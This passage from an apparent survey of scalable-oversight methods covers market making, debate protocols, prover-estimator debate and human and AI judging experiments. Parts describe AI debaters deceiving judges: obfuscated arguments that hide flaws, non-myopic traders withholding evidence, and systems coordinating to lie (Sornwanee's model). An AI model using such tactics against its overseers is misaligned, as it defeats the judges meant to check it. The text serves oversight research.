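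An expert who bets on a falsehood expects to lose if the judge checks it, so lies should be expensive even though the judge checks few of them. But someone has to take the other side of the bet. When a reader objected that the experts might cooperate to mislead the judge, Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of them advocates for the truth, and that it relies on enough experts wanting to do so. Two laboratory employees who own the same shares may not want to bet against each other. The reader also objected that the odds would depend on which expert could better afford to lose. Christiano answered that this is harmless if an expert is willing to risk as much as the judge's time is worth, and that a budget of attention points can help when no expert will risk that much.

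### Training a model to predict the judge

Hubinger turned payment for changes of mind into a way of training AI systems, which he calls market making.

1. One model, the market maker, predicts how likely a human is to answer yes at the end of the process.
2. A second model, the trader, writes an argument meant to move the human's opinion as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat the cycle until the predictions stop changing.

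The developer then discards the trader and questions the market maker. If no further argument would change the market maker's prediction, that prediction should match what the human would think after hearing every relevant argument.

The argument for expecting honesty is that the trader can be rewarded for exposing its own lies. Suppose it shifts the prediction with a false claim. At the next step, it can question a saved copy of itself from the moment it made the claim, find the contradiction and point it out. That shifts the prediction back and earns the trader another reward. If training goes on long enough, the market maker learns to discount such claims, and the trader gains nothing by making them.

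This depends on the trader being myopic, meaning that it chooses each argument only for the reward at that step. A trader that plans ahead would release its evidence in small pieces, like the expert with nineteen logs. Hubinger accepts the requirement because he thinks almost any approach to training safe systems will need some form of myopia. He also expects myopia within a single step to be easier to verify than myopia across a whole conversation, because a developer would only have to detect whether the model plans over several steps at all, not how far ahead it plans.

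Two other assumptions are harder to check. The first is that the human ends up more convinced by true arguments than by false ones, which Hubinger acknowledges may not happen. The second is that the process converges. Once the market maker correctly predicts the human's final opinion, the trader earns nothing, so it may do better by choosing arguments at random, because the market maker then could not predict which ones the human will hear.

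Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version on language models in *From Competition to Coordination*. The same model played both roles, and the market maker gave its own answer instead of predicting a human's. It stated a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader argued to shift that probability as far as possible, and the market maker answered again. The exchange ended after ten answers, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. This test of agreement is loose, since 0.40, 0.48 and 0.59 would pass it even though the favoured answer has changed.

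The researchers compared the accuracy of the final answer with that of the first on five sets of yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Models in the Qwen family gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. The GPT and Llama families gained about 3 and 5 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but each lost about a point on questions of justice. Two of the GPT models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, became less accurate on four of the five sets.

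These results are better evidence on whether a round of criticism helps a model answer questions than on whether market making produces honesty. The models followed prompts, and the trader was not trained with a reward. Gho and colleagues assumed that both roles acted in good faith and did not test deceptive traders. The first answer is also a weak baseline, because a model might have improved its answer by reconsidering the question without any criticism.

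The losses show one drawback of rewarding movement. A trader argues just as hard against a correct answer as against a wrong one, and sometimes it succeeds against the correct one. Human judges may have similar trouble. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) studied people who receive a second opinion alongside an AI's advice. It concludes that second opinions help people rely on the AI appropriately only if they don't see too many disagreements on tasks where the AI is right.

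### Paying for explanations

When an outcome will become known, a principal can pay experts for their arguments without rewarding them for being persuasive. The deliberation mechanism in *Tell Me Why* does this by adding a supervisor, who collects the experts' reports and makes the forecasts.

The mechanism addresses double counting. Suppose a supervisor starts at 50% and two experts each report an 80% probability that a model is above the danger threshold. If the experts relied on independent tests, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and the supervisor should report about 94%. If both read the same test log, the supervisor should report 80%. The supervisor can't tell which case applies from the two numbers alone, but can if the experts explain how they got them.

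The experts report one at a time. Each sees all earlier reports, then gives the supervisor a probability and a rationale explaining the information behind it. The supervisor makes a new forecast after each report. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays the supervisor according to the logarithmic score of every forecast, and pays each expert according to how much its report improved the supervisor's score. A persuasive but misleading report makes the supervisor's forecast worse, so the expert who wrote it loses money.

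Writing a rationale takes effort, and an expert could move the supervisor's forecast just as far with a probability alone. The supervisor therefore commits in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues prove that reporting both the probability and the rationale honestly is then a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that each participant's strategy is best at every stage, given what they have learned and how the others behave.

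The result depends on the supervisor keeping the commitment, which is against the supervisor's interest once a report arrives. If a well-informed engineer says "90%" and nothing else, a supervisor whose pay depends on accuracy would want to use that number. A software supervisor could follow the rule mechanically, but a regulator would find it hard to defend ignoring an unexplained warning from inside a laboratory if the warning proved right.

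### Missing evidence and the last word

All these rules make withholding evidence costly, but the cost may be too small to matter. Suppose an engineer knows of a failed safety test that should raise the reported risk from 10% to 60%. Under the market scoring rule, at $1,000 per point, the engineer can expect to earn $751 by correcting the forecast. If the correction would reduce the value of their shares by more than that, they will keep quiet. A second expert can't make the correction without knowing about the test, and an opponent in Christiano's scheme can't bet on a fact they don't know. Giving the second expert access to the logs may therefore matter more than the size of their fee.

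The last expert to report has an advantage only under some of the rules. If the principal scores against the outcome, the last expert earns nothing for adding nothing and is penalized for any error it introduces. If the judge's final belief decides the payments, nobody can answer a misleading argument made just before the deadline. Hubinger's procedure avoids this in theory by continuing until no argument changes the prediction, although Gho and colleagues had to impose a limit of ten answers. Christiano lets anyone with attention points left make a counterclaim at any time, so an expert may get the last word if the other runs out of points first.

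Information that is useful only in combination causes more trouble. Suppose the question is whether a model followed its instructions in a test. A coin toss determined whether the tester told the model to pass or fail. One expert knows the instruction and the other knows the result, and each fact alone leaves the probability at 0.5. Under the market scoring rule, both experts report 0.5, so the forecast never changes, even though together they know the answer.

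If the first expert explains what the instruction was, the second can work out the answer, move the forecast to certainty and earn 0.693. The first earns nothing for making this possible, so both experts would rather wait. The proof in *Tell Me Why* doesn't cover this case. It allows experts' information to overlap but assumes the separate pieces are independent once the outcome is fixed. Here, if the model followed its instructions, knowing the instruction is enough to know the result.

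A single trader who knows both facts can put them in one argument, so market making can handle small combinations. But if each argument has room for only one fact, a myopic trader may never present either, because neither changes the prediction by itself. A reader commenting on *AI safety via market making* described a related limit. If the answer is the sum of *N* numbers and each argument can add only two of them, the transcript the human needs grows in proportion to *N* under market making, but only with the logarithm of *N* in a two-sided debate.

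### Advisers who expect a second opinion

The market scoring rule penalizes a first expert who exaggerates, but most advisers face no such penalty. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, found that the mere prospect of a second opinion can make advisers less honest, contrary to what a principal might hope.

In their first experiment, 146 people estimated how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled. They saw only nine of the dots and earned a $5 voucher if they came within ten of the true number, which was 301. Each received advice from someone who knew the answer but earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. Some also received advice from a second adviser, who could study the whole grid but didn't know the exact answer, and who earned $5 if the estimate was accurate.

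First advisers who knew about the second adviser overstated the number of dots by 173 on average, compared with 105 for those who worked alone or didn't know about the second adviser. Of the informed advisers, 79% exaggerated by ten dots or more, compared with 51% of the rest. They also agreed more strongly with self-interested statements, for example that they wanted to maximise their own payoff. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that knowing about the second adviser gave them an excuse to look after themselves.

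The second opinion still helped the people receiving advice. With two advisers, 48% came within ten dots, compared with 29% of those who had only the conflicted adviser. In a second experiment, just giving people the option to buy a second opinion for $2 made the first advisers' advice worse. They exaggerated by 173 dots when the second opinion was optional and by 183 when it was free and certain, compared with 112 when there was no second adviser.

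A third experiment, with 215 first advisers, varied the quality and price of the second opinion. The better-informed second advisers knew the exact answer, while the others saw the grid for ten seconds.

| Second adviser available | Average exaggeration by first adviser | Estimates within ten dots |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer, costs $0.50 | 70 dots | 80% |
| Knows the answer, costs $3 | 115 dots | 46% |
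| Saw the grid briefly, costs $0.50 | 142 dots | 16% |
| Saw the grid briefly, costs $3 | 157 dots | 9% |

First advisers exaggerated least when a second adviser could easily expose them, even though they weren't fined for it. Sah and Loewenstein also report that the prospect of losing future business reduced the bias in a fourth experiment. The stakes in these experiments were a few dollars, and the second advisers never saw the first advice and earned nothing for correcting it, so the results don't test any of the payment rules above. But they suggest that a principal who brings in a poorly informed second expert may get worse advice from the first.

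An expert may also change its report to prevent a second opinion. In *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, Thordal-Le Quement models a principal who consults experts one at a time. In the simplest version, the truth is equally likely to be low, middle or high, and every expert knows which it is. Some experts share the principal's interests, while biased ones want the principal to believe the truth is as high as possible.

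If the principal can commit to asking only one expert, unbiased experts report the truth and biased experts always say "high". A principal who cannot commit will ask a second expert after hearing "high", because the first may be biased. When the truth is low, a biased expert may then prefer to say "middle", which the principal would believe without asking anyone else. If at least half the experts are unbiased, this incentive eliminates the equilibrium in which unbiased experts report all three values truthfully. An equilibrium in which unbiased experts only distinguish "low" from the other two values is still possible.

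When 90% of experts are unbiased and consultations are free, the principal's expected squared error is 0.142 if it commits to asking only one expert and 0.174 if it may ask a second. When 80% are unbiased, the errors are 0.248 and 0.196, respectively. The option of a second opinion therefore increases the error here only when experts are very likely to be unbiased.

Other assumptions give a more favourable result. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou study two experts who choose what to investigate before advising a principal, who can check their advice against each other. They prove that in one equilibrium an expert does as well as if it could commit to revealing its information truthfully. In Thordal-Le Quement's model, by contrast, the first expert's answer determines whether the principal consults anyone else, which gives that expert a reason to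 distort its report. A principal who decides beforehand to hear both experts removes that reason.

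## When theory says the honest side wins a debate

A principal who decides to hear two experts must also choose which two. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied that choice in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). In their model, the principal must pick a number, such as the size of a safety budget. Both experts know the ideal number exactly, but each wants the principal to pick a somewhat higher or lower one. They speak in turn, and the second hears the first.

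An expert with even a small bias can't pass on everything it knows. Suppose the ideal budget is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a lone expert always wants 0.1 more than the ideal. In the standard model, which Crawford and Sobel published in 1982, the expert can credibly reveal only whether the ideal is below or above 0.3. The principal spends 0.15 if the expert says "below" and 0.65 if it says "above". At an ideal of exactly 0.3, the expert wants 0.4, which is equally far from both budgets, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 0.3 the ideal is on. If the principal believed more precise reports, the expert would exaggerate.

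Krishna and Morgan proved that when two experts are biased in the same direction, the principal does no better by asking both than by asking only the less biased one, because neither has a reason to correct an exaggeration that suits them both. Asking a second expert with the opposite bias always helps. The principal still doesn't learn the exact number if each expert makes only one statement, but can learn it if the rules also allow a rebuttal. By this reasoning, a regulator gains little from asking a second employee who owns the same shares, and more from asking a critic of the company.

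The result depends on the experts speaking in turn. Atakan and colleagues note that Krishna and Morgan, in another 2001 paper, found an equilibrium in which experts who report simultaneously tell the whole truth. In equilibria of this kind, the principal responds to contradictory reports with an action that both experts dislike, so neither wants to contradict an honest colleague. But this requires that two honest experts always say the same thing. Two evaluators who tested a model against different targets may honestly contradict each other, and the principal would then punish them both.

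### Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

In Krishna and Morgan's model, experts can say anything without penalty, whether or not it is true. Economists call such messages cheap talk. If the principal can check that test logs are genuine, however, an engineer can withhold a log but can't invent one.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how much a principal can learn from evidence of this kind, even when both experts care only about winning. In its example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Productivity moved one way in 32 of the 40 rises and the other way in 8, but the politician doesn't know which way the majority went. Two economists know every case. One wants a higher minimum wage and the other doesn't.

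The politician has time to check only eight cases. Each economist can easily find four that fit, so four genuine cases from each side prove nothing by themselves. However, the economist with 32 cases can more easily meet an arbitrary demand, such as that the country's name must have seven letters. The politician can use this to find out who has more cases:

1. The politician publishes a random ranking of everything that either economist might submit.
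2. Each economist submits one item, and the politician checks that it is genuine and supports that economist's side.
3. The economist whose item ranks higher wins.

If each item is a single case, the economist with 8 of the 40 cases has the highest-ranked one 20% of the time, so the weaker side wins that often. If each item is a set of four cases, the economist with 8 cases can form 70 different sets and the one with 32 can form 35,960. The weaker side then has the highest-ranked set with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. The error rate falls only because the politician ranks whole sets. A politician who ranked the cases individually and compared each side's best would still be wrong 20% of the time, however many cases they asked for.

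Neither economist has to know what the other holds, because each does best by submitting its highest-ranked item. If the side that should win has *w* possible submissions and the other side has *l*, the wrong side wins with probability *l*/(*w* + *l*). The stronger side's advantage shrinks quickly when the evidence is close. If each submission is a set of four cases and the sides have 21 and 19 cases to choose from, the weaker side wins 39% of the time.

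When the two sides can't see each other's evidence, no rule can do much better in general. Heckett and Conitzer construct debates in which the wrong side wins with probability at least *l*/(2*w*) under any rule.

If each economist knows the other's cases, the politician can reduce the error to at most 0.0035%. The politician randomly highlights about one in 220 of the sets each side could submit, and decides in advance, by coin toss, which side wins for every pair of highlighted sets. A highlighted set always beats an unhighlighted one. The stronger side will have about 162 highlighted sets and the weaker side usually none, or one or two, so the stronger side can almost always find a set that beats everything its rival could submit. With this method, the error falls faster than any fixed power of the ratio *w*/*l*.

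If the full list of possible submissions is short enough to write down, a principal can quickly calculate how often a given rule will pick the wrong side. But deciding whether a debate has any rule that never errs is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large debate. More evidence for the right side can also make errors more likely. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, each side holds one move from rock, paper, scissors, and the side that should win always holds the move that beats its rival's. A principal who picks the winner of the game never errs. But if the side that should win holds all three moves, it can't tell which one to play, and the principal errs at least one time in six.

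For a decision about an AI model, the main weakness is that the ranking depends on how many cases each side has, regardless of their importance. One successful break-in can matter more than 500 failed ones. A developer could also run hundreds of easy tests to produce more favourable logs.

### The debate game for AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debate so that they would give honest answers to questions that people can't check. Their game has four steps:

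1. Both debaters see a question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner receives a reward at the loser's expense.

After training, the developer can simply ask for an answer without holding a debate.

Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Suppose Alice says there are 180 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are really 172. The judge can't count them all, so Alice must say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures must add up to 180, so at least one is false, and Bob picks a false one. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After ten halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, and the judge can check that. Christiano's bettors use much the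 same method to narrow their dispute about trees.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge working alone can answer only questions that a computer could solve quickly. With one expert, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check. A debate with enough rounds extends this to PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer given unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question.

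The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs on the last step. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. For human judges, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show where that is true.

### Misleading rebuttals and concessions

Many people's hopes for debate depend on factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a person breaking a difficult task into subtasks that they can solve in a manageable time. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski asked whether debate needs this assumption, and the discussion under the post covered true claims that have misleading rebuttals.

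Suppose Alice truthfully says that a model cannot break into hardened systems, and Bob produces a genuine log of a successful break-in. Alice knows that the target was misconfigured, but if the debate ends there, the judge will side with Bob. She could win by explaining this in a third statement, unless Bob had another misleading reply. True claims can have convincing rebuttals, but to win, the honest side must be able to answer each one in a way the judge accepts before time runs out. That is plausible for arithmetic, but less so if Alice's answer makes sense only to someone with years of experience in network security.

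The other dispute was about whether the rules should reward a debater who concedes. In the original game, a debater who changes their answer loses. Irving and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that fully trained debaters would already be using their best arguments. But the rule gives debaters no reason to admit mistakes during training.

If the penalty for conceding is too small, lying can become worthwhile. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1, and the opponent exposes a lie 60% of the time. A liar then expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points. If an exposed liar can concede with no penalty, the expected score rises to 0.4. With a concession penalty of 0.8, it is −0.08, so lying still has a negative expected score, and an exposed debater does better by conceding than by arguing to the end. But an honest debater who can't answer a misleading rebuttal in time will also choose to concede,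 making the judge surer of the wrong answer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob must know which of Alice's figures is false. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which the honest debater lacks this knowledge. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard subclaims, so that both debaters know the argument contains a flaw but neither knows where it is. The problem arose spontaneously in her experiments with human debaters, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take this as a sign that some debates will tend towards it.

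For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime, even if no existing computer could feasibly find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these subclaims is false but can't tell which. If he challenges the wrong one, Alice defends it truthfully and wins. To catch her, he would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

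The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument in which Bob finds no flaw. When the number really is prime, Alice can make the same argument honestly, and Bob will again find no flaw.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem for a more limited set of questions. Its protocols guarantee the honest side a higher expected reward even with limited computing power, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that for a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

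### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the steps as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or correct.
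4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process until it is simple enough for the judge to decide directly.

In each round, the judge says whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability he gave for the claim above them. Alice wins points if they don't fit and she predicted the direction of the error, and loses points if she predicted wrongly. The points at stake more than double each round, so one win outweighs all her earlier losses. If Bob lies about a true claim, his probabilities must either return to the truth at some level or conflict with the judge's final verdict, and an honest Alice wins points when that happens.

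If Alice is lying, Bob only needs to give probabilities that she can't tell from the truth. Suppose she claims that the 600-digit number is prime and divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, each equally likely to contain one. Bob says that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. One range contains a factor, but Alice doesn't know which, so her accusations are no better than guesses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find such probabilities with computing power not much greater than Alice's. Her expected reward for lying is therefore close to zero, and she does better by telling the truth when she can support it.

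The same example shows the method's main limit. If the number really is prime, Bob can give the same probabilities, each wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, and still reject Alice's claim. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. For example, a claim supported by a large majority of 99 studies is stable. A claim that depends on all 99 being right is unstable, because an error in one study, chosen at random, makes the claim false while leaving each study about 99% likely to be right.

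A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem, which had defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The new definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The protection against lies doesn't depend on stability, so the protocol errs towards rejecting claims. However, the protocol protects the judge only on average across many questions. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so the proof needs an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy before Bob chooses his. The main results cover questions for which a correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgement.

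Brown-Cohen and Irving show that Alice can build a stable argument whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They leave open how often such evidence exists, and whether a judge who sees three pieces can tell if they are independent. In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She noted that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also said that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples.

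Irving clarified in the same discussion that the two debaters need similar abilities and access to the same information. A stronger prover could hide a flaw that the estimator had no way of suspecting.

### A protocol that makes honesty a dominant strategy

Three of the researchers who corrected the theorem then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now says which are true and which are false. Everyone agrees beforehand how the answers combine, for example by majority vote. Bob can either show that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

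Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights to make their sum over all subclaims as small as possible. This smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*. Bob then picks a subclaim at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by *ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form one of those sets, so he picks a false one with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

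The table applies this to claims about 99 published papers.

| Alice's claim | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Lowest chance that one pick finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers support the conclusion, and 66 do | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Most papers support the conclusion, and 50 do | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 papers support the conclusion | 1 | 99 | 1% |

With a limit of 4, the protocol would accept the first claim for debate and reject the others immediately, even if they were true. Bob doesn't have to judge any of the papers himself. The judge must recognise whether Alice has broken the claim down properly and must answer the last subclaim correctly.

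If an argument has *d* levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With a sensitivity *ρ* of 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64. If Alice cares only about winning, she will be honest, because she can always win honestly when she has a suitable argument. But if she gains from a false verdict, she may accept a 1 in 64 chance of losing. The principal can deter her by repeating the debate. After 293 repetitions, the chance of catching her is at least 99%, and the judge has answered 293 small questions. The full argument contains 970,299 such questions if each claim has 99 subclaims.

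Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, and that this holds for every individual question rather than on average. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats the judge as a black box that it can only question. In the example above, any such protocol needs at least 63 questions to reach 99% reliability if every step has a sensitivity of 4. A better protocol might cut the number of questions to about a fifth, but it couldn't remove the limit on sensitive arguments.

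### Debates that tell the judge nothing

Every guarantee above for AI debaters requires that the judge can check something. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove what can happen when the debaters' statements are cheap talk.

Suppose one AI system must argue that a model is above the danger threshold and another that it is below. Each system's payoff depends only on the verdict, and each can say anything. Each side's most persuasive statement is then the same whether or not the model is dangerous, so there is an equilibrium in which both debaters say the same things either way. A judge who understands this learns nothing from the debate. In the worst equilibrium, the judge errs exactly as often as without a debate. A less careful judge may do worse, because confident falsehoods can be persuasive.

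This is a worst case, and the same debate may have other equilibria in which the arguments are informative. Chen and colleagues accept that other researchers have found competitive debate informative in some settings, but they prove that the reward for winning doesn't guarantee informative arguments by itself. Heckett and Conitzer's politician avoids the problem by checking the cases, so the economists can't submit whatever they like.

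Chen and colleagues propose rewarding both debaters for how much their statements reveal about the correct answer. They prove that with this reward, in the equilibrium best for the judge, the judge errs no more often than without a debate. But they assess competitive debate by its worst equilibrium, so the proof doesn't show that collaboration beats competition. The proof also assumes a reward that the principal can't calculate without knowing the correct answer. In practice, Chen and colleagues instruct the AI systems to collaborate.

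Small changes in the rules can also reverse the outcome. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers AI systems that all know which of two answers is correct. They commit to an answer one after another, and each wants the human to pick its own. The human must accept a unanimous answer. Otherwise, each system presents evidence for its answer over many rounds. In one case, the true answer is slightly easier to support, and the systems slightly prefer the human to be wrong.

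With two systems, a split means the true answer wins, so neither system wants to be the one that lied. With three, any two can outvote the other, and they all lie because they all slightly prefer a wrong verdict. More generally, the systems tell the truth when their total number is even and lie when it is odd. The pattern reverses if the true answer is slightly harder to support and the systems slightly prefer the human to be right. A principal would have to know the systems' preferences, and how convincing the truth is, before deciding how many to ask.

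### The threshold and extinction questions

The debate theorems can help with part of the threshold question. If the claim is that a model broke into a particular system, the debate can end with the judge checking whether the exploit works. But OpenAI's definition of "Critical" refers to many hardened systems, and someone must decide how many count as "many" and what "hardened" means.

Suppose the principal decides that a model is above the line if it can break into at least 20 of 100 test systems, and a developer reports that the model broke into 5. If the model is really above the line, the developer has misreported at least 15 of the other 95 results, so checking one of those 95 at random has at least a 15 in 95 chance (about 16%) of exposing a false report. A developer who reports 19 break-ins may have misreported only one of the other 81 results, which a random check would find one time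 in 81. Li and colleagues' protocol therefore works well for models far from the line. For a model just below it, where a regulator would most want a debate, the protocol would reject even an honest claim as too sensitive to a few results.

If the judge has no reliable view of what it means for a target to be hardened, checking can't settle whether one was. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if people's judgements are systematically biased, for example if they find claims with a negative tone less probable. Alice could exploit this because she chooses the wording of the subclaims. Irving replied that such bias can ruin the result even if the debate works perfectly, and that it may be possible to design protocols that withstand some kinds of bias. On matters of judgement, the theorems guarantee at most that the debate's outcome will match what the judge would have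 concluded after examining the whole argument.

None of these results applies to the extinction question. Krishna and Morgan assume that both experts know the answer, but nobody does. Heckett and Conitzer's rule needs a supply of checkable cases, and there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Breaking the question down doesn't help if it leads to subclaims such as "a system far more capable than people would pursue goals of its own", which the judge can't check any better than the original question. A hundred arguments may also share one assumption, in which case they provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

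The theorems also assume that one side is right and can show it. On the extinction question, experts may disagree solely because their priors differ. Picking a winner would then reward one honest expert and penalise the other for having a prior the judge doesn't share.

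## Experiments with AI systems debating before a weaker judge

The debate theorems assume players who find the best strategy and a judge who can reliably check the last step. Researchers have tested whether debate between language models leads imperfect judges to the truth. In the standard design, they choose questions whose answers they know, have two strong AI systems argue, and ask a weaker AI system or a person for the verdict. They count how often the verdict is correct.

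The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without hidden information the same year. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

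Most experiments measure only how much debate helps the judge at inference time. Researchers prompt already trained models to debate and record the verdicts. Few experiments train the debaters with the verdict as their reward. Only those that do can test the incentives in the theorems, because a model that is just prompted to debate gets no reward for winning.

### Assigned and chosen sides

In many experiments, the researchers decide which answer each AI system defends. A consultant with an assigned side argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right, so a judge who always believes it is right as often as the consultant. If the consultant knows 75% of the answers, a debate that leaves the judge at 65% is better than trusting a consultant with an assigned side but worse than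 trusting one that chooses its own.

Open consultancy is therefore the harder baseline to beat. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) knew of no public experiment with human judges and a leading AI model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

Whether a debater can choose its side also affects what the judge can learn from a disagreement. Suppose a critic that is free to agree objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 10% of correct ones. A judge who initially gives a solution a 50% chance of being wrong should raise that to 89% after an objection. If the critic is ordered to object to everything, its objection doesn't show what it believes, so the judge should stay at 50% unless the content of the objection helps.

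### Human judges

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each pair, they assigned one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 to argue for the true claim and another to argue for the false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. They told each copy to keep to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise move towards the same position.

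The human experiments had 507 participants in all. Those in the main debate condition picked the claim they believed, read one debate and picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy among people who questioned a single consultant went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started lower, so it finished only about nine points ahead.

Combining verdicts helped more. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by their stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants.

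AI judges gave mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although chance could explain that drop, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Using a panel of AI judges was no safer when every member was the same model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 11.1% of the time, and judges in a wrong minority switched to the correct one 27.8% of the time.

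Recchia and colleagues studied how well people check an AI adviser's answers without help from an opposing debater. They had 106 freelancers each answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the model's answers were usually but not always correct. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up.

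The group with suggestions got 73% right and the other group 74%. The model was right on 75%, so participants' research did no better than accepting its answers. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, explaining that they had found nothing to contradict the answer.

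In a debate, an opponent is supposed to point out the contradiction that these participants failed to find. The main experiment had no opponent, but a preliminary one with 192 people and an older model showed some of them an argument for each answer. Those people were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. The arguments may have helped, but people would still have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer.

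Deference can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions, and a person knows the answers to 20% of them and accepts the model's answer on the rest. Together they score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 80%, better than either alone, even though the person never caught an error on a question they couldn't already answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains part of an influential 2022 result in which people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On the factual questions in that study, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right.

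### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both debaters choose which position to argue. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic then decides whether it agrees with the solution and explains why. After further speeches from both, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

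The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on correct and on wrong solutions. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
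|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
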